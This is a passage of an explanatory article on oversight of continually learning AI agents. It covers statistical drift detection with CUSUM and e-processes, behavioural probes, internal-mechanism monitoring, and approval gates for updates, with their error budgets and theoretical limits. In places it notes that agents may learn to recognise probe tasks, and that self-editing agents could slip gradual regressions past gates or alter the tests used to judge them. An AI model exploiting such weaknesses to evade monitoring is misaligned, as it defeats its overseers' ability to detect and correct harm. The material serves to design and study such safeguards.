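|---|---|---|
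| Inputs | Mix of tasks; share of text from outside sources | The agent may handle the new work just as well |
| Behaviour | Refusal rate; pattern of tool calls; blocked attempts; results on fixed probe tasks | Most of these also change when the inputs change |
| Outcomes | Confirmed policy violations; reverted edits; complaints | They arrive late, or never |

A rise in refusals could mean that the agent has become more cautious or that more people are asking it for malware. Fixed probe tasks help to separate the two. The company gives a copy of the agent the same tasks every day, so a change in the inputs can't explain a change in the results. However, the agent may learn to recognise the probes, as it may with any repeated test.

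Blocked attempts are especially useful for detecting drift. If the coding agent tries to deploy code and the server rejects the command, the company learns of the attempt immediately and nobody is harmed. Changes in tool calls are harder to interpret. An agent that stops running tests before pushing code has probably become careless, but an agent that stops calling an old search tool may have found a better one.

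### The CUSUM statistic

The classic way to detect a change in a stream of observations is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. It needs two probability distributions: *f*₀, which describes the agent when it is healthy, and *f*₁, which describes it after the change the company fears. For each new observation *xᵢ*, the detector computes the log-likelihood ratio

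*Zᵢ* = ln(*f*₁(*xᵢ*) / *f*₀(*xᵢ*)),

which is positive if the observation is more likely after the change than before it. The detector adds this to a running total, resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative, and raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold *h*:

*S*₀ = 0, *Sᵢ* = max(0, *Sᵢ*₋₁ + *Zᵢ*), alarm when *Sᵢ* ≥ *h*.

Without the reset, months of good behaviour would build up a large negative total, and an agent that became dangerous would not trigger the alarm until its bad behaviour had cancelled that total out. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses the same rule on a much shorter scale to find the step at which a model's reasoning turns from uncertain to confident.

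Suppose 1% of an agent's actions normally violate a policy, and the company wants to know if the rate rises to 2%. A violation is twice as likely after the change, so it adds ln 2 = 0.693 to the total. A clean action is slightly less likely, so it subtracts ln(0.99/0.98) = 0.0102. About 68 clean actions cancel one violation. If *h* = ln(100,000) = 11.5, 17 violations in a row would set off the alarm.

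At a steady 2%, the violations are more spread out, and the total rises by an average of

0.02 × 0.693 − 0.98 × 0.0102 ≈ 0.0039

per action. This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, a measure of how easily data can tell them apart. The survey *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) identifies it as the quantity that governs the trade-off between delay and false alarms. Dividing *h* by it gives the approximate delay, which is 11.5/0.0039, or about 2,900 actions. The table repeats the calculation for rarer violations, with the detector tuned to each change.

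| Change in violation rate | Average rise per action | Actions until the alarm | Violations by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 2% | 0.0039 | 2,900 | 59 |
| 0.1% to 0.2% | 0.00039 | 30,000 | 60 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 0.014 | 820 | 8 |

The coding agent's certificate counts tasks instead of single actions. At 300 tasks a day, with a reviewer checking every one, the company would need about 100 days to notice that the harm rate had doubled from 0.1% to 0.2%. By then the agent would have received another 480 updates.

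The threshold also controls how often false alarms occur. If nothing changes, the average wait for a false alarm is at least roughly *e*ʰ, which is 100,000 observations here. *Drift-Resilient Predictive Interference Management* (2026), a paper on radio networks, explains that this wait grows exponentially with *h* while the detection delay grows only linearly. A company can therefore make false alarms much rarer with little added delay, and accepting more of them speeds up detection only slightly. If the coding agent's company accepted a false alarm every 1,000 tasks, or about twice a week, it would still need around 18,000 tasks to detect the doubling.

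In the first two rows of the table, the agent commits about 60 violations before the alarm. When violations are ten times rarer, the alarm takes ten times as long, so the number of violations before it stays the same. That number may be acceptable if each violation is a badly labelled commit, but not if each is a deleted customer database. For severe harms, the company should investigate the first case without waiting for a statistical result. It can also use CUSUM to monitor a more frequent event that tends to precede the harm, such as blocked attempts to delete data, if it has some evidence that the two are correlated.

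A better statistic would not shorten these delays much. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Gary Lorden's work, describes his 1971 proof that CUSUM's worst-case delay is close to the minimum when false alarms are rare. *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (2026) reports that Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM is exactly optimal if the distributions before and after the change are both known, but it calls that assumption extremely oversimplified in practice.

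A wrong guess about the change can greatly delay the alarm. If the violation rate rises from 1% to only 1.4%, a detector tuned to 2% still subtracts more for clean actions than it adds for violations, on average, so its total keeps falling back to zero. *Many Steps into One* (2026), a paper on how agents reuse memories, finds that the alarm still comes eventually in such cases, but the delay can grow exponentially with *h* instead of in proportion to it.

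The same paper applies sequential testing to single memory items. Before an agent can trust a stored item with an error probability of δ, someone has to audit about ln(1/δ)/D uses of it, where D is the same kind of divergence. The system then certifies the item, retires it if it goes bad, and may later start again. This would show a company which memory to remove, but an item that the agent rarely uses may never collect enough audits.

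### Tests that allow constant checking

Testing for drift after every observation can cause many false alarms, because each check adds to the chance of one. A company without a good model of its agent might prefer such a test because it is simpler. The test compares the recent average with the old one and raises an alarm if the difference is significant at the 5% level. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) ran it on recorded data in which nothing had changed, and it gave a false alarm in 75% of the streams.

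Anytime-valid tests let the company check after every observation without this problem. They work like a series of bets. A bettor starts with one unit of money and stakes some of it on each observation being worse than the company claims. Let *p*₀ be the claimed limit on the violation rate, and let *Xᵢ* be 1 for a violation and 0 for a clean action. After *n* observations the bettor has

*Wₙ* = (1 + λ₁(*X*₁ − *p*₀)) × … × (1 + λₙ(*Xₙ* − *p*₀)).

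The stake λᵢ may depend on everything that happened before observation *i*, but not on observation *i* itself, and it must be small enough that the bettor never goes into debt. Statisticians call *W* an e-process. If the company's claim is true, no way of choosing the stakes makes money on average, and the chance that *W* ever reaches 1/α is at most α, by Ville's inequality. To keep the chance of a false alarm over the agent's whole life at or below 5%, the company raises the alarm when the bettor has 20 units.

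A bettor who has played against a healthy agent for a year may have almost nothing left when the agent goes wrong. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, solve this by starting a new bet, with a new unit of money, at every observation. The detector *M* follows either the total wealth of all the bets or the largest one. If τ is the time of the alarm and nothing has changed, the bets can't be worth more on average than the money put into them:

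E[*M*_τ] ≤ E[τ].

Since *M* is at least 1/α when the alarm sounds, the average time to a false alarm is also at least 1/α. CUSUM is a special case. In the first example, it corresponds to a bettor who doubles their money with each violation and loses about 1% of it with each clean action. Starting afresh weakens the guarantee, because false alarms are now rare but will eventually happen.

Shin and colleagues' method doesn't require the observations to be independent or to come from one fixed distribution, so it suits an agent whose tasks depend on earlier ones. But the claim about healthy behaviour has to hold at every step, given what came before. An agent that averages 0.1% over a year but reaches 1% during a week of database migrations can set off the alarm even if the agent itself hasn't changed.

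Conformal test martingales don't need a stated violation rate. They rank each observation by how unusual it is compared with earlier ones, turn the ranks into p-values, and bet that the p-values will stop being evenly spread. They assume that without drift the observations are exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally likely. A learning agent tends to break this assumption whether it is getting better or worse.

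These methods usually require someone to choose in advance how to measure unusualness, according to Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*. Their detector instead chooses what to look for as the data arrive. In one version, a language model reads recent texts and proposes yes-or-no questions about what may have changed. The detector scores each new text on these questions, subtracts the average score of a fixed set of older texts, and bets on the difference. The false-alarm guarantee is exact only as the older set grows without limit, though in their tests 30 older texts were enough to keep false alarms under control.

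### Results on language models

Li's experiment concerns products that one language model runs and another, the judge, scores. If the scores fall, the product may have got worse or the judge may have changed. To tell which, Li keeps 200 items with fixed human scores and has the current judge rescore one of them after every five items of ordinary work. The product can't affect those scores, so a change in them must come from the judge.

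Li spliced changes into streams of 1,200 recorded items, always at item 300, and repeated each test 60 times. On a set of rated chatbot answers, the e-process detected a switch of judge from Gemini 3.1 Pro to the slightly more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash in 97% of runs, with a median delay of 498 items. It gave false alarms in 3% of unchanged streams. Page–Hinkley, an older method that Li calibrated on extra data, detected the switch in only 8% of runs and gave false alarms in 8% of unchanged streams. The fixed items also need to be rescored often enough. With 50 fixed items, rescored a quarter as often, Li's system wrongly attributed a large change in the judge to the product in 48 of 60 runs.

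Detecting a fault in the product was harder. When quality fell on a single topic, the detector caught it in 41 of 60 runs on the chatbot data and 56 of 60 on a set of summaries. A detector that pooled all the topics never caught a mild fall. The coding agent's company should therefore track database migrations separately from routine edits, although each group then has less data and needs a stricter threshold. Li's paper is a single-author preprint, and its product faults were artificial.

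Some other detectors work within a single answer or task. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) trains a CUSUM-style detector that responds an average of 12.2 tokens after a model starts to make things up. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes E-valuator, which uses an e-process to judge whether a task in progress is likely to fail. Setting its threshold from past tasks instead of using 1/α makes the alarm more sensitive but weakens the guarantee. A company could use such tools to stop a bad run, but would have to track their results over many tasks to learn whether the agent had drifted.

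Evidence on longer periods is mixed. *Recursive Governance* (2026) reports a simulation in which the detector flagged all seven agents with artificial drift and none of the ten normal ones. But the drifting agents were easy to spot because their scores were 3.3 to 8.3 times the alarm threshold. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) used a harder test. It developed its rules on GPT-4o-mini and applied them unchanged to two other models. One rule, CUSUM, caught 6 of 18 drifting conversations with Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 with Gemma 3 12B. A second rule caught 11 and 16 of them, but also flagged 6 and 3 of the 12 conversations that weren't drifting. A detector that transfers this badly between models could also stop working as one agent learns, so the company should retest the detector along with the agent.

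### From an alarm to an intervention

An alarm does nothing by itself, so the company needs to decide in advance what should follow. Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, built a controller that makes this choice automatically. It watches for changes in a classifier's inputs, confidence and calibration, and uses them to guess what kind of drift has occurred. It then asks for the correct labels of a random sample of recent cases and calculates an upper limit on the current error rate:

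*U*ₜ = *R̂*ₜ + rad(*n*ₜ, δ),

where *R̂*ₜ is the error rate in the sample, *n*ₜ is the number of labels, and the second term is a margin that shrinks as *n*ₜ grows. The margin is wide enough that *U*ₜ stays above the true rate throughout the run with probability 1 − δ. If *U*ₜ is within the tolerated rate, the controller chooses a cheap correction or none. Otherwise it stops answering, hands cases to a fallback such as a human reviewer, and schedules a rollback or retraining.

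In the main experiments, the tolerated error rate was 20%, and labels arrived 50 steps late. The table gives results on medical images from a succession of hospitals.

| Method | Safety violations | Steps to detect drift | Steps to recover | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm only | 46 | 22 | 210 | 3.2 |
| Scheduled retraining | 9 | 35 | 96 | 41.5 |
| Constant adaptation | 3 | 18 | 74 | 58.0 |
| Controller without *U*ₜ | 7 | 19 | 98 | 18.7 |
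| Controller with *U*ₜ | 0 | 20 | 62 | 24.6 |

The full controller detected drift only two steps sooner than the alarm-only system, so almost all of its advantage came from what it did after detection. Constant adaptation detected drift faster but cost more than twice as much and still allowed three violations.

Lamaakal and colleagues tested image classifiers with a 20% limit, which is far easier to check than the coding agent's 0.1%. At 0.1%, the controller would again need ten days of clean, labelled tasks before it could let the agent continue. The controller would be more practical for the agent's more common faults, such as edits that break the tests.

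An intervention can also be narrower than a full rollback. *Trivium* (2026) describes a method for agents that store causal knowledge in memory. After a CUSUM alarm, the method re-examines only the affected parts where it can and keeps the rest of its evidence. This requires the company to know which parts the change affected.

Earlier work in control engineering shows how monitoring can locate a fault precisely. Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2024), in *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, studied neural networks that steer physical systems. Their certificate is a mathematical function learned alongside the controller, not a record of a test. For safety it is a barrier function *B*, which assigns a number to every state of the system and must meet three conditions:

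- *B* is at least zero in every starting state.
- *B* is negative in every unsafe state.
- Wherever *B* is at least zero, its rate of change plus *B* is also at least zero.

Under the third condition, *B* cannot shrink faster than *e*^(−*t*), so it never drops below zero and the system never reaches an unsafe state. One monitor checks these conditions at each state the system visits, and estimates the rate of change from two successive readings. A violation shows which condition failed and where, often before anything unsafe has happened. A second monitor estimates the time left before a violation and warns if it is too short.

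The flagged states become new training data for both the controller and the barrier function, and the cycle repeats until the monitor detects no more violations. Yu and colleagues report that this process improved safety on two control tasks. Their results don't prove that the repaired certificate is correct, since the monitor checks only the states it encounters. A coding agent also has no obvious equivalent of *B*, because its state includes text and code that nobody knows how to reduce to one reliable number. The agent's company can still save the exact circumstances of each failure, so that the repair and the next test both cover them.

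### Late labels and moving baselines

These delays are this short only if the company soon learns whether each action was harmful. If reviewers check one task in ten, noticing a doubling takes 1,000 days instead of 100. If a leak takes three months to discover, the delay grows by three months. Blocked attempts and probe results arrive faster, which is another reason to watch them even though they are only indirect evidence of harm.

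It is also hard to decide what to compare a learning agent with. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) simulated five agents that exchanged answers to 50 questions, ten of which had answers that changed over time. Agents that never replaced an old memory fell to about 20% accuracy on those ten, no better than chance, so the agents had to learn in order to remain useful.

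The researchers put the same questions to the agents throughout and condensed the changes in their answers into one number. A detector that took its normal range from an early period raised repeated alarms as the agents learned, while one that used the latest 200 steps mostly did not. But when one agent began to give bad answers very gradually, the moving range shifted with it, and the detector raised few alarms even as the other agents became less accurate. Once a lasting change fills the reference period, a detector with a moving range treats it as normal. CUSUM has the same weakness if its baseline moves. Helm and colleagues conjecture that no detector can both ignore all legitimate learning and catch every adversary.

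The effect is large even without an adversary. Suppose the coding agent's harm rate doubles smoothly from 0.1% to 0.2% over 100 days. A detector that compares each ten-day period with the previous one has to detect a rise from 0.1% to about 0.107%. By the same formula, detecting that rise would take 4.6 million tasks, or 42 years.

The company can reduce the problem by choosing a separate baseline for each signal. It should compare harmful actions and blocked attempts against the certified version until somebody certifies a new one. It can use a moving baseline for coding style and choice of tools, because it wants them to change. Choosing a baseline for refusals is harder, since an agent that learns to stop refusing harmless requests may also refuse fewer harmful ones. Separate probes for harmless and harmful requests would help.

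A correct alarm may mean that the agent has improved. Zhou and colleagues applied their detectors to an AI scribe that drafts clinical notes in a hospital rheumatology department, using notes from the 60 days before and after a known model update. The detectors that adapted to the data found the change faster than those with a fixed measure. One of them also described the change in words: doctors less often had to restructure the draft or delete irrelevant material. Many of the rheumatologists agreed that the notes had improved. The hospital's staff found these descriptions more useful than an alarm alone, though Zhou and colleagues warn that a described change may only accompany the real cause.

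### Monitoring internal mechanisms

A developer could monitor the parts of the model that produce its behaviour instead of waiting for the behaviour to change. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes checking whether the mechanisms behind refusal remain intact after each update, for three reasons. First, if researchers had identified, for example, 50 internal features that implement refusal, they could check those 50 instead of sampling from an endless range of prompts. Second, they could run the check after every batch of updates. Third, a mechanism might weaken before the model fails any behavioural test, which would give the developer an early warning.

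The early warning would be the most valuable because the behavioural statistics take so long, but the Initiative says the necessary tools don't exist yet. Current methods for interpreting a model assume it stays fixed, whereas training could move a function to other parts of the network. The check might then indicate that refusal had disappeared when it had only moved, or find the old features in place although they no longer controlled the answer.

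Checking the weights would also miss changes in memory. Shao and colleagues' coding agent refused far fewer malicious requests when it used its memory, although its weights were the same. Its refusal mechanism was presumably intact but less active. The developer would have to record the model's internal activity while the agent worked with its memory loaded to see this. A company that rents its model from a provider usually can't do that.

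Lamaakal and colleagues' controller already uses a simple internal signal, the difference between how the classifier represents recent and older inputs. But it passes both sets through the current model, so it can detect changes in the inputs but not in the model. Monitoring a learning agent requires passing the same inputs through its old and new versions. Helm and colleagues think that internal activity, tool calls and memory writes might reveal a hostile change earlier than the agent's answers do, but they still expect a conflict between tolerating learning and catching slow drift.

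A developer could test the early-warning claim by running a fixed set of harmful requests through each of the coding agent's 33 weekly versions and recording both the refusal features and whether the agent refused. The features would be useful if they started to weaken several versions before the agent started refusing less often, and stayed steady while its refusal rate did. Until a developer has shown this for its own model, it could bring a behavioural test forward when the features change, but it shouldn't postpone one because they look unchanged.

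## Testing each update before it takes effect

A drift detector finds a harmful update only after the agent has begun to use it. An approval gate tests the update first and keeps the current version unless the update passes. The hypothetical coding agent would need such a test every five hours. Even if each approval looks sound, a long series of them can leave the agent much worse, because small errors and concessions add up.

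Suppose a gate has a 5% chance of approving any given harmful update. If it tests twenty harmful updates independently, the chance that it approves at least one is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

If all 33 updates the coding agent receives in a week were harmful, the chance would be 82%. If only two of the twenty updates were harmful, it would be about 10%. But the company doesn't know in advance how many will be harmful, so a guarantee has to allow for all of them being harmful.

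Small losses can add up even if every test result is correct. Most gates allow a small loss, because noise and trade-offs between goals would otherwise block almost every update. If each update may score one point lower than the version before it, the agent's score can fall twenty points over twenty updates.

### Bio-creep

Regulators sometimes approve a new drug because it is not much worse than an existing one. If the new drug then becomes the standard for the next trial, approved drugs can get gradually worse, which statisticians call bio-creep. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied the same problem in medical software that keeps learning, after US regulators proposed letting manufacturers update such software under a pre-agreed plan. (Jean Feng, the lead author, is a biostatistician, not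 the Feng who proposed autonomy certificates.)

Their simulated software sorts patients into ill and healthy. Sensitivity is the share of ill patients it identifies, and specificity is the share of healthy patients it clears. An update is acceptable if it improves one measure and makes the other at most five points worse. They compared several approval policies:

- **Fixed** keeps the original version.
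- **Blind** approves everything.
- **Reset** tests each update against the last approved version.
- **Baseline** tests each update against the original version.
- **Bad Approval Count (BAC)** tests each update against every version approved so far, and limits the expected number of bad approvals.

In one simulation, each update lowered either sensitivity or specificity by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, alternating which one fell. Each update was acceptable compared with the version just before it, but any two consecutive updates together lowered both measures. In another simulation, the proposed updates improved for fifteen rounds, then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. The table gives the final specificity and sensitivity.

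| Policy | Steady decline | Alternating decline and improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 78.7% / 78.8% | 69.7% / 69.7% |
| Blind | No better than guessing | 71.2% / 71.1% |
| Reset | 71.9% / 71.5% | 80.1% / 80.1% |
| Baseline | 77.8% / 77.9% | 74.9% / 74.9% |
| BAC | 78.1% / 77.8% | 79.9% / 79.9% |

Under Reset, the software lost about seven points on each measure after roughly nine approved updates. Baseline largely prevented this, but in the second simulation it let the software lose much of what it had gained, because even a declining version still compared well with the weak original. BAC did well in both simulations because it compared each update with the best earlier versions as well as the original.

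The coding agent's certificate sets a fixed limit of 0.1% on harmful actions, so concessions on harmful actions can't add up as long as every version has to meet that limit. Concessions can add up in anything the company measures against the previous version, such as how many tasks the agent completes. Cursor's rule for Composer is to release a checkpoint unless it finds a significant regression. This rule has the further weakness that an update passes more easily when the developer collects less evidence, because a small test rarely finds a significant regression. Feng and colleagues' policies instead require evidence that the update is acceptable.

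*HarnessX* (2026) reports a similar failure in a language-model agent that edits its own harness. Its gate gives the agent two attempts at each task and rejects any edit that makes the agent fail a task it could previously solve. On one benchmark, five edits of the same type passed while small harmful interactions between them built up. The sixth brought a visible 14.0% regression, although no single edit had broken the rule. Allowing two attempts can hide this kind of decline. If the chance of solving a task falls from 90% to 70%, the chance of succeeding at least once in two attempts falls only from 99% to 91%. This is a single case, but it shows that the problem isn't confined to simulated medical software.

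### Spending an error budget

A gate can limit accumulated error by giving all its tests a shared error budget. For a total of 5%, it could allow the *k*-th test an error chance of

αₖ = 0.05 × 6/(π²*k*²),

the same schedule that Usama and Qadir use. The allowances never exceed 5% in total, because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6. The chance of at least one error can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, so the guarantee holds even if the tests are not independent.

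The drawback is that each test has to be stricter than the last. Suppose the coding agent's gate requires a run of trials with no harmful action, long enough to show that the rate of harmful actions is below 0.1% at the permitted error. The last column of the table gives the chance that an update passes if its true rate is 0.01%, a tenth of the limit.

| Update | Permitted error | Clean trials needed | Chance that a good update passes |
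|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 3.0% | 3,500 | 71% |
| 10th | 0.03% | 8,100 | 44% |
| 33rd (one week) | 0.003% | 10,500 | 35% |
| 1,752nd (one year) | 0.000001% | 18,400 | 16% |

By the end of the year, the gate would reject five out of six good updates.

BAC avoids this steady tightening by applying its budget to a moving window. In the simulations, it allowed an average of at most 0.2 bad approvals in any 15 rounds, and each test's share of the budget became available again once the test left the window. This keeps the gate usable, but bad approvals can slowly accumulate. For the coding agent, the same limit would permit more than 20 a year.

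Even this looser budget delays improvement. When the simulated developer kept retraining on a growing set of data, so that most updates helped, BAC ended with a specificity of 95.4%, close to Blind's 95.8%. But its average over the whole run was only 85.8%, compared with 92.8% for Blind, because patients waited longer for the better versions.

Another of Feng and colleagues' policies lets developers earn back part of the budget by proving that a version is better than the previous benchmark. Ordinary approvals don't restore any of it, because a developer could otherwise keep replenishing the budget by switching between two equally good versions. Feng and colleagues conclude that none of their automatic policies can control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updating. They suggest that experts review the software thoroughly every couple of years, with the automatic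 gate handling updates in between.

### Reused tests and changing conditions

An error budget assumes that each test is fair, but a company that tests 33 updates a week will be tempted to reuse the same tasks. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) simulated a developer who learned only whether each update had passed and used those results to fit the next update to the test. The original model was already the best possible, so every change made it worse.

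Over 50 tests on the same 100 cases, a gate that allowed a 10% chance of error on each test approved at least one inferior update in 75% of runs. The measure of quality was AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The gate's results implied that AUC had risen by at least 0.02, but it had fallen by 0.025 on average. Procedures that spread a 10% error allowance over all 50 tests kept the chance of any bad approval to 10%.

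The simplest correction is very strict. Each result can change what the developer proposes next, so 15 tests could involve any of 2¹⁵ − 1 = 32,767 proposals. Dividing a 10% budget equally among them leaves 0.0003% for each. In a second simulation, where most proposals were improvements, the standard correction approved two updates out of 15 on average. The best new procedure approved 5.5 and ended with an AUC of 0.80 instead of 0.75. This procedure passes an approved update's share of the budget on to later tests. The developer also submits an updating plan in advance, and the procedure applies a smaller correction when the real updates resemble the planned ones.

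The coding agent's company could do the same by returning only "pass" or "fail" from its tests, as well as keeping them secret and out of the agent's memory.

Changing conditions are harder to handle. In one of the 2019 simulations, the ranking of versions changed repeatedly, so an update that looked better during its test could soon become worse. BAC ended with a specificity of 63.2%, compared with 77.2% for the original version without any updates.

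*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) proposes a gate that adjusts how cautiously it approves updates. It runs several approval strategies side by side, from approving everything to approving nothing. After each batch of results, it multiplies each strategy's weight by *e*^(−λ × loss), where λ controls how fast the weights change, so strategies that lead to bad predictions lose influence. The system can also abstain, which incurs a fixed loss. If conditions change by no more than a stated amount each round, the system's average loss stays below the loss from abstaining plus a chosen margin.

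The best fixed strategy differed across four simulations, two with changing conditions and two with stable ones. The learning gate, which chose among 12 strategies, matched or beat the best one in all four. On ten years of intensive-care records, the loss of a model that never changed rose from 0.08 to 0.10, while the learning gate kept average loss near 0.08. Approving every update blindly did better, at 0.075, because most of the updates were good, though nobody could have known that in advance.

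For the coding agent, abstaining would mean passing a task to a human programmer. This could work well for common faults whose results arrive quickly. It works less well for rare, severe harm, because the average loss can stay low even if the agent deletes a customer database.

### The statistical Gödel machine

In the 2000s, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a "Gödel machine", a program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite will help. Systems that learn from noisy data cannot produce such proofs. *SGM* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, October 2025) describes a "statistical Gödel machine", which replaces the proof with a statistical test. It runs the current and proposed versions under matched conditions and accepts the proposal only if the evidence shows an improvement within an error budget shared across updates. Because every accepted update must show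 an improvement, the rule permits no small losses on the tested measure that could add up over many updates.

A proposal first goes through a short, cheap screening. If it looks promising, it goes on to a longer confirmation with new random seeds, so that a lucky screening result doesn't count twice. The basic version spends some of its budget in every round, giving round *t* of *B* the allowance

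δₜ = δ / (*t*(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*B*)).

Wu and colleagues also propose spending the budget only when a proposal reaches confirmation, since the system can't accept a bad update during screening. They added an artificial gain of four percentage points to proposals and tried both versions on them. The new version accepted the first proposal it tested at confirmation, while the basic version tested four there and accepted none. But the two versions ran their confirmation tests in different rounds, so luck may explain part of the difference.

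On CIFAR-100, a standard image-recognition benchmark, the machine accepted one of ten real proposals. The accepted proposal changed two training settings and raised accuracy from 56.05% to 61.56% across 30 paired training runs. On ImageNet-100, another image benchmark, the machine rejected a proposal that looked 2.9 points better in a quick screening test because it was 4.0 points worse in 12 longer runs.

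The published rule has a flaw when it uses betting, the method described earlier for drift detection. The bettor gains money when a proposal beats the current version, and the machine accepts the proposal once the bettor's wealth reaches 1/δ. But the wealth carries over to the next proposal, so after a real improvement has pushed it past the threshold, a slightly harmful proposal could pass because of the earlier evidence. The machine could avoid this by starting each proposal with one unit of money and a threshold of 1/δₜ. The CIFAR-100 decision isn't affected, because it used a confidence bound instead.

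Wu and colleagues did not test the method on language-model agents, and they acknowledge that 30 training runs per confirmation would be expensive for large systems. Their tests measured performance, not harm. A version of the coding agent that completes more tasks could pass this gate even if it leaks more passwords, so its company would need a separate test for harmful actions.

### SEA: a gate with fewer things to change

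*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, July 2026) adapts this idea to language-model agents in a system called SEA. The agent can change only a small "steering adapter" and a versioned harness, never the underlying model. In the reported runs, the adapter was a set of probabilities for choosing among short strategy instructions, and learning changed those probabilities. Every structural edit to the harness creates a new version, so a reviewer can tell which version the agent used for a given task. These limits make updates much easier to inspect and undo than Composer's, which change all the model's weights.

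To test a harness edit, SEA runs the old and new versions on the same tasks and calculates a lower bound on the gain. It accepts the edit if

lower bound − ε*W*₁ ≥ −tolerance.

*W*₁ measures how far apart the two versions' sets of rewards are, and ε is an estimate of how strongly a change in the agent alters the conditions it will later face. The test compares each edited version with the current one, so a tolerance above zero could add up over many edits, as it did under Reset. The error allowance for the *k*-th test is proportional to 1/(*k* ln²(*k* + 1)), which shrinks more slowly than 1/*k*². With the same 5% total, the 1,752nd test would get about fifteen times the allowance it would get under 1/*k*².

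Sengupta compared SEA with a control version whose learning components did nothing, using 52 software-repair tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. With the model GLM 5.2, SEA solved 28 tasks and the control solved 24. With a GPT model, SEA solved 34 and the control solved 29. Each figure comes from a single run. The four extra successes with GLM 5.2 are weak evidence, even if SEA solved every task that the control did. In that case the two versions differed on only four tasks, and if each was equally likely to favour either version, all four would favour SEA one time in 16.

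The results provide even less evidence about the gate. Sengupta left the statistical test for harness edits out of these runs because it took too long, and the score counts solved tasks, not harmful actions. The gains may come from SEA's other components, such as tests that the agent writes for itself and a search that checks small edits as it goes. Sengupta also doesn't claim to have proved the combined system safe, because the original guarantees assume that the agent isn't changing the data and tests used to judge it.

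### A limit on classifier gates

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, argues that a large class of gates must eventually fail. The theorem concerns classifiers, which look at some features of an update and predict whether it is safe. Let δₙ be the chance that the gate accepts the *n*-th update if it is unsafe, and let TPRₙ, the true positive rate, be the chance that it accepts the update if it is safe. Scrivens wants a gate to meet two conditions over an endless series of updates:

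- The sum of all δₙ is finite, so the gate has some chance of never accepting an unsafe update.
- The sum of all TPRₙ is infinite, so improvement never stops.

The theorem assumes that the features of safe updates follow one fixed distribution and those of unsafe updates another, and that the two overlap. The gate then has to satisfy

TPRₙ ≤ *C* × δₙ^β,

where β lies between 0 and 1, and *C* is larger when the two distributions are easier to tell apart. As the gate reduces the chance of accepting unsafe updates, it also has to reject more safe ones that look like them.

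For example, suppose the gate gives each update a score, and the scores of safe and unsafe updates form two bell curves whose centres are one standard deviation apart. Even the best possible gate then faces this trade-off:

| Unsafe updates accepted | Safe updates accepted |
|---|---|
| 5% | 26% |
| 1% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 1.8% |
| 0.01% | 0.3% |

If δₙ shrinks like 1/*n*^*p*, with *p* above 1, the inequality limits TPRₙ to a multiple of 1/*n*^(*p*β). The sum of these terms is finite if *p*β is above 1, and Scrivens shows that a suitable β exists if the overlap is large enough. The gate would therefore accept only a finite number of improvements, even if every later proposal were safe. The theorem covers the 1/*k*² schedule above.

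Some slower schedules avoid this, such as Scrivens's example of 1/(*n* ln² *n*), which is almost the same as SEA's. But Scrivens also proves a limit for any finite number of updates, whatever the schedule. With the bell curves above, if the δₙ can total at most 1 over a year of 1,752 updates, the best gate would accept about 21 of them, even if all were safe. If they can total at most 0.05, it would accept about two.

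Adding up the δₙ treats every proposal as unsafe. If only 1% are unsafe, the expected number of unsafe approvals is a hundredth of that sum. A company with good reason to believe that few proposals are unsafe could use a less strict gate, although a learning agent's past proposals may not predict its future ones well.

In *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, Scrivens (2026) tested eighteen safety gates on a 240-weight neural network that steers a simulated robot past three obstacles. The updates were small random changes to the weights, and only about 19% left a safe network safe.

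Three of the gates were designed for this task and ran for 500 updates. One, trained once on 200 examples, accepted 37% of unsafe updates and 42% of safe ones. Another, retrained during the run, rejected every update after step 42. The third accepted 9% of unsafe updates and 5% of safe ones. The other fifteen combined different kinds of classifier with three ways of describing the weights. Two deep networks classified their training examples perfectly, but their false acceptances in use totaled 52 and 57.

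All eighteen gates failed Scrivens's conditions, but this is weaker support for the theorem than it sounds. A gate with a constant error rate fails by definition if it runs forever, and none used a shrinking error budget. In another experiment, with artificial data, the best classifier accepted 86% of safe updates and 18.5% of unsafe ones, and Scrivens counted that as a failure too. The gates also had very little information for telling safe updates from unsafe ones. In three other simulated robots, the centres of the safe and unsafe distributions were less than a tenth of a standard deviation apart. The experiments do show that inspecting a network's weights is a poor way to judge whether it is safe.

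### Whether more evidence escapes the limit

An approval gate can run the updated agent on trial tasks instead of evaluating the update by its weights, and it can run more trials if the result is unclear. Each trial reduces the overlap between the distributions of results for safe and unsafe updates, whereas the theorem assumes that this overlap stays the same.

In Scrivens's inequality, *C* equals *e*^(β*D*), where *D* is the Rényi divergence, a measure of how different the two distributions are. For *m* independent trials of the same kind, the divergence is *m* times as large, so the limit becomes

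TPRₙ ≤ (*e*^(*mD*) × δₙ)^β.

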